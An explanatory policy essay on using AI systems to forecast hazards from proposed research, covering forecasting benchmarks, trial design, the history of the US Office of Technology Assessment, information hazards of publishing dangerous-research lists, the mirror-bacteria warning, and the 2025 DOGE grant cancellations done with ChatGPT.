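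There is much less evidence on the kinds of questions a funding agency asks. The agency needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if it funds a project and what will happen if it doesn't. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts interviewed there thought AI was still behind superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that ForecastBench's resolved questions are mostly the shortest-term ones. Both people and AI have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, and a hazard forecaster has to anticipate surprising advances. GPT-5.4's chance-level results on scientific advances suggest that AI has trouble with this.

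The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, to study conditional forecasts. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens in both cases. This solves the selective labels problem within the game because no outcomes are missing, but laboratories are much more complicated than Freeciv.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the same game in *Is Capability a Liability?* and found a problem that applies more directly to catastrophes. They had about 30 models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing, as epidemics do. Each model gave a range of values, including a high one with an estimated 10% chance of being exceeded. In one test, the models received 12 weeks of measles cases from an American state between 1928 and 1962 and had to forecast the rest of the season. More capable models were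 more accurate two weeks ahead (the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

The more capable models extrapolated the growth further and raised their high estimates too much, while their low estimates barely changed. When growth was steady, the more capable models did better, as expected. This pattern also held for influenza, perhaps because its outbreaks overshoot less. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for runaway inflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

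Merrill and colleagues also found that the reversal disappeared when they scored the same forecasts as yes/no questions. Most AI forecasting benchmarks use such questions, so a model could top a leaderboard without anyone detecting this fault. In hazard review, the fault would tend to make a model overestimate the size of an outbreak, which leads to false alarms rather than missed dangers. The study appeared in May 2026 and doesn't cover the newest models, but it is a good reason to test hazard forecasters on the size of possible harm as well as on whether something will happen.

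An agency should therefore treat a strong general record as a reason to try a forecaster on hazards. But that record is poor evidence that the forecaster can predict the last steps from a usable result to a disaster, because neither the AI nor the people it matched have had any feedback on forecasts of those steps.

### A fair trial

A fair trial would compare AI alone, reviewers alone, and reviewers working with AI on the same proposals. The organisers might take 2,000 proposals from an agency's normal intake, add planted ones, and have the AI assess them all. For each proposal, they would randomly assign some reviewers to work with the AI and others to work without it, so that nobody judges the same proposal both ways. All three groups would read the same documents, and each could refer the same number of proposals, perhaps 250, for closer study. Without that limit, a group could catch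 more dangers by referring more proposals.

Reviewers working with the AI would write down their own verdict before reading the AI's assessment, then decide whether to change it. The organisers could count how often the assessment led a reviewer to correct a mistake and how often it led one to abandon a correct answer. The combination may not do better than the AI or the reviewers alone. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a study in which help from a language model made people's forecasts 23% more accurate. But when Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in 2024, they found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions.

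The planted cases would show how many known dangers each group catches. If the AI catches 80% and reviewers 65%, and their mistakes are independent, the trial needs about 140 planted cases for a good chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible. To judge the ordinary proposals, the organisers would need a separate panel of perhaps 15 experts, with plenty of time and no access to the AI's or the reviewers' verdicts. They should report how the panel split, and score the two groups separately on proposals where nearly all the experts agreed. They should also reword and resubmit a sample of proposals, to see whether the reviewers or the AI change their answers more.

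Developers replace their models every few months, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The organisers should keep the planted proposals secret so that they don't end up in a later model's training data, and should write some new ones for each round.

In a few years the agency would also know what the approved projects found. Disagreements between the AI and the reviewers would be hardest to settle when the agency had refused funding. If the expert panel thought a disputed proposal was borderline, the agency could use a lottery to decide whether to fund it under close supervision, which would reveal some of the missing outcomes. If the panel thought the proposal might help to start a pandemic, the agency should refuse it and accept that it will never find out whether the AI or the reviewers were right.

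## What technology assessment offices show about official foresight

Governments tried to foresee the harms of new technology long before anyone proposed using AI to do so. Several parliaments set up offices for technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects to advise a parliament or government. The best known was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. By law it had to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which is close to what people now want from a hazard forecaster.

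### How the American office worked

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The office's board could also request one, as could its director after consulting the board. An outside scientist who foresaw a danger had to persuade one of these people to request a study.

The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. It decided which studies went ahead and had to authorise the release of each major report, so the director had no right to publish one that the board wanted to keep back. According to the Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the law allowed the office to publish its findings except where national security forbade it or the board chose to withhold them under the exemptions in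 freedom-of-information law.

A full assessment by the Office of Technology Assessment took one to two years. According to the office's *The Assessment Process*, staff assembled a panel of experts and interested parties for each major study. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Staff wanted a wide range of views and did not ask the panel to agree. After staff and outside experts reviewed the report, it went to the director and then the board. Most reports set out options for Congress without recommending one.

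The office's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, when the office had about 200 staff. It produced about 750 publications, or roughly 34 a year, ranging from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

### From early warning to answering requests

Congress first considered a more independent body. In the original bill, only four of the board's 11 members would have come from Congress, and the president would have appointed four members of the public. Representative Jack Brooks objected that the president would control the board by seven votes to four (Kunkle, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, 1995). The House then voted to fill it entirely with members of Congress.

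A council of outside experts was supposed to help choose subjects, but the board bypassed it on the first study. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, wanted a report on generic drugs to settle a dispute in his subcommittee, and the board approved it rather than wait a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

The Office of Technology Assessment did try to look further ahead. In 1977 it reserved about a quarter of its project money for subjects that did not yet concern Congress but probably would, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* (1978). Russell Peterson, who became director in January 1978, drew up his own list of priorities. The board disliked this, and he left after about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, concentrated on answering committees' questions and stayed for 14 years.

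In 1984 the office published a study that doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Supporters of the plan accused the office of political bias and of revealing secrets. Kunkle writes that the charge about secrets did not hold up, but that the office largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. A hazard forecaster whose client can close it would be under the same pressure to avoid such subjects, and outsiders might never learn which questions its staff had avoided.

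### A warning about nuclear waste

In 1978 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study whether the United States could dispose of nuclear waste in the ocean. Other committees soon had it widen the study to every method of disposal. Congress was already debating legislation, so the staff sent committees memos and testimony while still working on the study, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive for the 'NEW to the OTA Archive' Category* recounts.

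In July 1980, a memo from the Office of Technology Assessment urged the government to test dry storage of used fuel at reactor sites, which became the main focus of the Energy Department's storage programme. The staff also pointed out the merits of charging electricity companies a compulsory fee for disposal. By April 1982, when the office published a summary of its findings, bills in both chambers and the president's budget included the fee. These details come from the foreword to the office's *Managing Commercial High-Level Radioactive Waste* (1982), so the office was judging its own influence.

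Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act later that year and included the fee. It did not create the independent waste agency the summary had proposed, but it asked for a study of the idea.

The Office of Technology Assessment published its full report, *Managing the Nation's Commercial High-Level Radioactive Waste*, in 1985, after the law had passed. The staff warned that the Energy Department's draft plan allowed for no delays and had no backup sites. They advised the department to investigate four possible sites for each underground repository instead of three, and to put two forward for licensing instead of one.

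The warning about relying on one site was sound, but Congress ignored it. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state fought the project, and the government stopped work on it around 2010. The United States still has no repository for this waste and has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their used fuel.

The office's forecasts in the same study were less impressive. The 1982 summary expected 72,000 tonnes of used fuel by 2000, but the actual amount was a little over 40,000, partly because companies cancelled many of the reactors they were building. The 1985 report expected that if the department followed the office's plan, two repositories would be fully running by 2008 and 2012, even after serious delays. The department never followed the plan, so that forecast can't be tested.

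### Whether the office foresaw hazards

Nuclear waste was already a known problem when the office's summary appeared, and used fuel had been piling up at reactors for two decades. Studies usually began with a request from a committee, so most subjects reached the office only after someone in Congress had noticed them.

Its work on genetically engineered organisms followed the same pattern. In 1982, researchers proposed releasing altered bacteria to protect crops from frost, which caused a public dispute. The office reported on such field tests six years later. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Little risk seen in moving genetic tests from lab to outdoors*, the report found little environmental risk in the small tests carried out or planned so far, and named ignorance of ecological effects as the biggest problem for larger ones. It suggested ranking proposed tests by risk so that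 regulators could concentrate on the worrying ones, as the National Academy of Sciences had already recommended.

The office's reassurance has held up, since researchers have run thousands of field tests without a known ecological disaster. A science panel reached a similar conclusion in 1989, though the activist Jeremy Rifkin called its report "irresponsible public policy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*. But the office had assessed a danger that others had already raised rather than finding a new one.

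Nobody appears to have systematically compared the office's 750 or so publications with what happened later. The Congressional Research Service cites one critical review, written by Richard Sclove for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Sclove found that the office failed to identify effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, or when one technology sets off a series of others. A hazard forecaster would need to be good at identifying such effects, because several harmless studies can be dangerous in combination.

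It is also hard to say how often legislators acted on the reports. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* judged that they only occasionally had a clear effect on Congress. In 1979 a senator relayed colleagues' complaints that most of the studies were gathering dust in a warehouse. The office's influence was harder to trace because it usually listed options, and almost any law would match one of them.

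### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both chambers in 1995, promising a smaller government, and cut Congress's own agencies too. Many of them thought the Office of Technology Assessment had a liberal bias. Supporters and opponents more often complained that its reports arrived too late. Some took 18 months or more, and by then Congress had often made its decision.

The official argument was that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, praised the office's work but said that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service could do it instead. There was some overlap. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1988), a review of how federal agencies managed the risks of field tests, came out about six weeks after the office's own report on field tests. But GAO mostly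 examined existing programmes, and its head said that taking on the extra work while his own budget was being cut was "not too feasible", as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

Kunkle points out that the office had survived by giving committees what they asked for, but this also made it easier to argue that another agency could replace it. A body that gave unrequested warnings would have been harder to replace, but Peterson's experience suggests that Congress might have closed it sooner.

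Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The House included $6 million for this in its 2020 budget bill, but the final version left it out.

### The offices that survived

European parliaments copied the idea but changed the design. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, has also taken up part of the work.

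| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Who does the work | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Its own staff, with contractors | A report taking one to two years |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | Its staff, with approval from a board of legislators and outside experts | Its own staff and visiting doctoral students | A briefing of about four pages |
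| German parliament's technology assessment office, since 1990 | A parliamentary committee | A research institute under contract | A long report |
| European Parliament's science and technology panel, since 1987 | A panel of members | Mostly outside contractors | A study with policy options |
| GAO's science unit, since 2019 | Congress, or GAO's head | GAO's own staff | A technology assessment or a short briefing |

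The British office avoids the complaint about lateness by writing four-page briefings, which leave little room for original analysis. In Germany, the staff work for a research institute and not for parliament, which gives them some protection from politicians who dislike a finding, but a parliamentary committee still has to accept each report before it appears as an official paper. This design also doesn't guarantee an office's survival. Denmark's government withdrew its funding from a respected technology board in 2011, and the board had to continue as a private foundation.

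A 2011 report by the German office came closer to foresight than most. It described how, in a long power cut across a wide area, water, food supplies and medical care would begin to fail within days. Engineers already knew such power cuts were possible, but the report explained how failure in one service would cause failures in others, the kind of connection Sclove found missing in the American reports.

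GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress then had it create a larger science unit, which planned to grow from 49 staff to as many as 140. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government is run, found that no agency was clearly responsible for watching for emerging science and technology issues for Congress, and recommended creating an office to do it.

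The German office's horizon scans have combined software-assisted searches with expert judgment, and GAO's science unit has a laboratory for testing new methods of data analysis. None of these offices appears to have published a test of whether AI found hazards earlier than its staff did.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Any early-warning office faces a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His examples include a British royal commission of the early 1900s that thought the main problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads.

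Faster assessment by AI would ease the dilemma only where the relevant knowledge already exists. Suppose an agency can easily change a three-year project only during its first six months. An 18-month study would come a year too late, whereas an AI system might collect the same published evidence in a day. But the ecological effects that worried the American office in 1988 were still unknown, and someone had to run experiments to learn them. AI may also speed up the research itself, which would leave the agency less time to change the project.

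Officials sometimes fail to act on warnings they already have. In 1898, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't complete its ban until 1999. A quicker forecast would have made little difference. People remember this case because the warning turned out to be right, so it can't show how often officials should act on early alarms.

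Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer choices they could easily reverse, instead of looking to better forecasting for the answer. A funder could follow this advice by paying for a risky project in stages and reviewing it before each one. The advice stops working once a team publishes a dangerous method, because nobody can withdraw it. Forecasts, even poor ones, are therefore more useful for hazardous research than for most technologies.

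### Lessons for a hazard forecaster

The American office was independent of the president but not of Congress, its client and its only source of money. An agency that funds research would have similar power over a forecaster it paid for, and might not welcome warnings about its favourite projects. A separate budget, and a director whom the agency can't dismiss, would help. So would letting the forecaster examine research that nobody has asked about, with money reserved for it, as the American office tried in 1977. But officials may ignore a completely independent forecaster if it never answers their questions.

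A right to publish matters for the same reason. If the client controls release, outsiders can't tell whether the forecaster found nothing or the client suppressed the findings. Some warnings about hazardous research will be too dangerous to publish in full, but the forecaster could still publish how many it issued and how the agency responded.

The US Office of Technology Assessment could not make anyone reply to a warning, but the head of a federal agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Agencies carry out roughly three in four GAO recommendations within four years. Most concern faults in existing programmes, which are easier to accept than a forecast of future harm. A similar duty to answer hazard warnings would at least leave a record of which ones officials rejected and why, and researchers could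 later check whether the officials had been right.

Other features of these offices don't suit AI forecasting. A body that produced about 34 publications a year, with a new panel for each major study, could not review the 50,000 proposals in the earlier example. Its practice of offering options without choosing between them would also be a poor fit, since a forecast that people can check has to include a probability.

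Producing warnings faster would create another problem, because someone has to read them. The 2019 review found that the number of congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. An AI system that sent them hundreds of long reports a year would probably have less influence than the memos on nuclear waste, which were short and reached the committees while they were still writing the law.

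## Whether a list of dangerous research helps attackers

A hazard forecaster that worked well would produce a short list of the research most likely to help someone kill large numbers of people. An agency would use the list to decide what to review or refuse, but it could also help an attacker decide what to try. This makes the list more awkward to publish than most of what technology assessment offices wrote.

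### Ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The most obvious kind is detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, which a forecaster's list doesn't need to include. Two other kinds matter more for such a list.

An idea hazard exists when a general idea is dangerous even without details, because a skilled person can work them out. Showing that something is possible can be enough, as with the atomic bomb. An attention hazard exists when someone draws attention to a dangerous idea that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker "faces a vast search task", and anyone who points out the most promising ways does part of the search for him.

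A forecaster that reads published papers would mostly create attention hazards, since anyone could already find those papers. But if it were the first to notice that several unremarkable studies add up to something dangerous, its warning would reveal a new idea.

### What a list is worth

Suppose two of 1,000 possible research directions are dangerous. An attacker who picks one at random has a 0.2% chance of picking a dangerous one. If a forecaster publishes a list of 20 directions that includes both, an attacker who picks at random from the list has a 10% chance, 50 times higher. An attacker who tries five directions would hit at least one of the dangerous ones about 45% of the time with the list and 1% without it.

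Gain to the attacker = precision of the list ÷ base rate

A more precise forecaster produces a list that is more useful to an attacker. In the hypothetical screen of 50,000 proposals, 0.01% of all proposals were dangerous, compared with 0.9% of those flagged. An attacker who picked at random from a leaked list of the flagged proposals would therefore be about 90 times as likely to get a dangerous one as an attacker who picked from all 50,000. If independent experts narrowed the list so that 14% of it was dangerous, that figure would rise to about 1,400.

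These figures cover only the choice of direction. If one group in 1,000 had the skill and money to carry out its choice, the list of 20 would raise a group's chance of success from two in a million to one in 10,000. Real attackers also don't choose at random. A trained virologist who had already narrowed the field to 40 directions, including both dangerous ones, would only double her chances by reading the list.

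Defenders gain too. A health agency that can afford to study 20 directions would cover 2% of the dangers on average if it chose at random, and all of them if it used the list. So publishing is a trade, and its value depends on how much harm the defenders can prevent once they know where to look. If the list makes a harmful attack *g* times as likely, publishing reduces the expected harm from attacks only when:

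Share of the harm that defenders can then prevent > 1 − 1/*g*

For a 50-fold gain, defenders would have to prevent more than 98% of the harm, but for the virologist's twofold gain, preventing 50% would be enough. The formula leaves out accidents and honest mistakes, which a published list could also prevent.

### Whether attackers would use it

Capable states may already know what is on the list, so publishing it may tell them little. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, accept this argument when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated. Such attackers can find an easily discovered hazard themselves, so sharing it adds little risk and helps defenders. Publishing even an easy discovery is risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

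Another argument is that attackers seldom follow the scientific frontier. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried anthrax and botulinum toxin, and then killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin. Military scientists had worked on all three agents decades earlier. This suggests that a list of unfinished research would interest few terrorists.

Attackers seem to notice what their enemies fear. According to a history of biological weapons cited by Lewis and colleagues, the Geneva Protocol's ban persuaded Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and Japan then developed and used them. Lewis and colleagues also cite reporting that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. The motives in both cases are uncertain, but if the accounts are right, public worry encouraged both programmes without providing any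 technical help.

Others argue that defenders need the information more than attackers do. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics said the paper should not have been published. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

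Secrecy also stops other people from correcting errors. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally received the strain, their tests contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins.

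A hazard forecaster would make mistakes like this far more often. In the list of 20, 18 entries are false alarms, and if the list is secret, most of the specialists who could identify them will never see it. The agency can't safely test the entries in a laboratory either. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that demonstrating a threat can add to the information hazard, and advises taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological danger. Criticism on paper is therefore the main way to find the false alarms, and it requires showing the entries to someone.

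To weigh these arguments, Lewis and colleagues recommend considering the worst case and how much the information contributes to it. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. At worst, the botulinum finding could have led to a new terror weapon, and they lean towards at least limited disclosure. The mousepox finding contributed more to its worst case, vaccine-resistant smallpox, so publishing it needed a stronger justification.

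They add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. This rule is reasonable for a single finding, but a forecaster produces thousands of uncertain warnings. An agency that followed the rule strictly would keep nearly all of these warnings secret and repeat the botulinum mistake on a large scale.

RAND has tried to turn such judgments into a procedure. In the working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) score a finding's probability and impact on five-point scales and combine the scores into four levels of risk. Researchers can publish low-risk work freely, but at higher levels they may have to withhold methods or data, and in rare cases stop the project. An agency using this procedure would have to score its forecaster's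 whole list as a single document. Scoring the entries one at a time would underrate the danger, because each entry might already be public and the hazard comes from the selection.

### The mirror-bacteria warning

Scientists recently faced this choice over mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making such bacteria, recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that research with that goal not be allowed and that funders refuse to support it. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria and that predators, such as viruses and amoebae, would fail to control them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants.

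The idea was not new. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* according to which mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Many people had seen this as an advantage. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in *Regenesis* that mirror life could be safely contained because it would not interact with other life. Church later signed the warning. According to the WHO, scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but nobody had assessed them thoroughly. The warning was therefore mostly an attention hazard, though a large one because it came with a 299-page technical report.

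According to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, David Relman, one of the 38, said at a Stanford event that the group had first looked for a fatal flaw in its logic, hoping to find one, but had not found one.

The technical report gives two main reasons for going public. First, well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror bacteria with funders' support, and would probably have made them eventually if nobody had objected. Second, making them within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. The warning therefore gave attackers little they could use soon, and governments still had time to build safeguards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The bioengineer Drew Endy, another of the 38, told Stanford (2024) that people must speak up ten years in advance to have a chance of changing course. He also worried that the warning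 would add to a general fear of biotechnology.

The response was quick. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists later reactions, including an endorsement from Germany's biological safety commission and a briefing from the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. It also proposes a way to detect mirror life, which the British government's experts had said current surveillance could not do. In July 2026, the U.S. government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban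 on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

The mirror bacteria case is good evidence that a public warning can stop well-meaning research early, but much weaker evidence that publishing a forecaster's list would be safe, because nearly everything about the case favoured publication. Nobody could make the bacteria yet, the basic idea was already in print, and a ban would rule out little useful work because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without making whole organisms. None of these conditions would hold for a danger that a small team could create next year.

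The case also can't show how attackers reacted. Anyone who became interested in mirror bacteria because of the warning would probably need many years to act on that interest, and would not announce it. It is also hard to compare the case with quieter warnings, because outsiders rarely hear about it when scientists privately persuade a colleague to drop a dangerous project.

We also do not know that the danger from mirror life is real. According to slides from the National Academies, the hazards depend mostly on two assumptions, that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognise it. Publication at least lets scientists outside the original group test the reasoning behind both.

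### How fears leak without a list

An agency that publishes nothing can still reveal which research it considers dangerous. A refused applicant and her colleagues know that reviewers found something alarming in her plan. If a funder stops a grant midway, public records can show the change. A halt in publication can also give research away, as it did when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb.

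Under the July 2026 policy, the outside panel must report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. Even a count could be revealing if it showed one refusal in a field with three laboratories. The panel could publish combined totals for all fields. Agencies could also use the same wording for every refusal, but then applicants couldn't correct a misunderstanding.

False alarms make a list of dangerous research somewhat less useful to attackers. Many of the projects that US agencies stopped in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, so an attacker who used them as a guide to pandemic weapons would have wasted their time. As forecasters improve, refused projects will become a better guide for attackers.

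People also reveal what they are worried about when they put questions to a forecaster. The RAND Forecasting Initiative runs a public forecasting project on mirror life that aims to map the likely routes to it and their bottlenecks. Regulators need to know the bottlenecks because those are the best places to add controls, but by Lewis and colleagues' reasoning, information about them is also the most hazardous. Asking in public is easier to defend for mirror life, which is already widely known, than for a danger that only a regulator has noticed.

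An agency could hide its real questions among decoys. If two of its 20 suspect directions were dangerous, an attacker who saw the list and picked one at random would have a 10% chance of choosing a dangerous one. Adding 180 harmless directions would reduce that to 1%. Human forecasters would find the extra questions exhausting, but an AI system could answer them cheaply. The decoys would have to look plausible, and the agency should not let them cast suspicion on the harmless research they describe.

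The partners in a scanning system could leak what it looks for. NTI proposes using AI to monitor early-stage research for worrying trends, in an effort led by governments together with research institutions, publishers, AI developers and laboratory suppliers. Each partner would need to know some of what the system looks for, and a supplier that receives a list of materials to watch could infer much of the rest.

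### Coarse, late or private warnings

A completely concealed warning is useless, so an agency has to choose how much to reveal, when, and to whom. Suppose the 1,000 directions in the example fall into 20 categories of 50, and the two dangerous ones are in different categories.

| What the agency does | Attacker's chance of picking a dangerous direction | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the list of 20 | 10% | None |
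| Names the two categories | 2% | They must examine 100 directions instead of 20 |
| Publishes the list after two years | 0.2% for two years, then 10% | Outsiders can't help or correct errors until then |
| Warns only those who can act | 0.2%, unless the warning leaks | Anyone the agency overlooks can't help |

Coarse categories suit rules that thousands of people must follow. The July 2026 policy's list of seven outcomes already works this way. The categories must stay broad, because a category that contains only three research directions reveals almost as much as a list of them. But broad categories do little to warn a researcher who doesn't realise that her work belongs in one.

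Delay makes sense when defenders will have a countermeasure ready in time, such as a vaccine already in trials. Delay would have been a mistake for mirror bacteria, because the technical barriers to making them weaken as related research advances. Lewis and colleagues also warn against trying to impose secrecy late. A public dispute over whether to release a result, like the one over the ferret experiments on H5N1, draws attention to the result and shows attackers which approaches experts consider dangerous.

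Private warnings offer the best balance of benefit and risk when only a few people need to act. An agency could tell one laboratory to change its experiment and a few vaccine developers to prepare. The botulinum case suggests that sharing information privately can also correct errors, since a few other laboratories with access to the strain were enough to show that the original claims were wrong. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying the identity of anyone who receives hazardous information, though whoever controls access can abuse that power.

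A private warning would not have worked for mirror bacteria, because researchers and funders in many countries needed to act, and any of them might have started a project without knowing the danger. The agency knows which university team is working on the farm-animal virus, so it can warn them directly. The agency would need to issue a public warning only if it had reason to think that other, unidentified laboratories were planning the same experiment.

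## Who runs the forecaster and who sees its output

When an agency warns researchers privately, outsiders can't tell whether the warning was honest. Whoever runs a hazard forecaster could delay a competitor, protect a favoured project or stop research for political reasons, and describe each decision as a safety judgment. A more accurate forecaster wouldn't prevent this if its operator could choose which forecasts to act on.

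### Five possible operators

| Operator | What it could see | What it could gain from a biased result | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding agency | Every application it receives, including those it rejects | Cover for political decisions, or protection for its own programmes | Courts, the legislature and government auditors |
| Independent reviewer | Whatever the law obliges agencies and universities to hand over | A bigger budget from many flags, or happier paymasters from few | Courts and the legislature |
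| AI company | Whatever its clients send | Delays for competitors and clearance for its own research | Clients and regulators, if they can inspect the model |
| Intelligence service | Secret and foreign research as well as published work | A new weapon, or a pretext for stopping a rival | A few legislators and judges with security clearance |
| International body | Whatever its member states agree to share | Favour with the states that pay for it | Member states, which often disagree |

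Funding agencies have the most information about research that hasn't happened yet. *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data* (Ikeda and Thakur, 2025) reports that the US government makes about 100,000 research awards a year and rejects 4 to 12 applications for each one, which means it receives between 500,000 and 1.3 million applications. Ikeda and Thakur want agencies to run AI over all of them to predict the topics and timing of future results. Their goal is economic benefit, but a hazard forecaster could use the same applications. It would still miss research funded by companies or foreign governments.

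An intelligence service could see some of that missing research, but it might prefer to keep a danger secret and exploit it. America's National Security Agency reportedly did this for years with a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In 2017 someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and within weeks criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

An international body would have more legitimacy but much less information. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. Research would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material, because ideas can't be weighed and counted like uranium.

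The least risky arrangement is probably for an independent body to run the forecaster, with a legal right to the funder's files, while the funder still decides on grants. Neither could then stop a project for political reasons without the other noticing. The third-party panel in the July 2026 policy could run the forecaster, but it would need the power to request proposals that agencies haven't forwarded to it.

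### Political screening in 2025

Recent events in the United States show what can happen when the same officials screen grants and control the funding. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting group, cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants worth over $100 million. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, two DOGE employees asked ChatGPT whether each project related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters, and did not define DEI. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that DOGE staff acknowledged they had not examined any applications when choosing grants to flag.

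The results included obvious mistakes. According to court documents described in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026), ChatGPT flagged a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system. Officials using ChatGPT also labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI. Asking whether a text relates "at all" to a subject sets a very low threshold for a flag. That can be reasonable if an expert then reads the file, but DOGE cancelled grants without expert review.

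In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government tried to blame ChatGPT for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse the discrimination. She ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

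Other agencies used simple word searches. In a lawsuit by University of California researchers, the National Science Foundation (NSF) told the court that it took its search terms from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz. Higher Ed Dive's *Ctrl+F* lists some of them, including "biases", "equitable" and "historically". With this list, the NSF chose grants "using general criteria" instead of assessing each one. The NIH cancelled a nearly $200,000 grant for research on dementia among Black women because of the phrase "structural racism". It cut at least $2.6 million from projects that used the phrase, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*.

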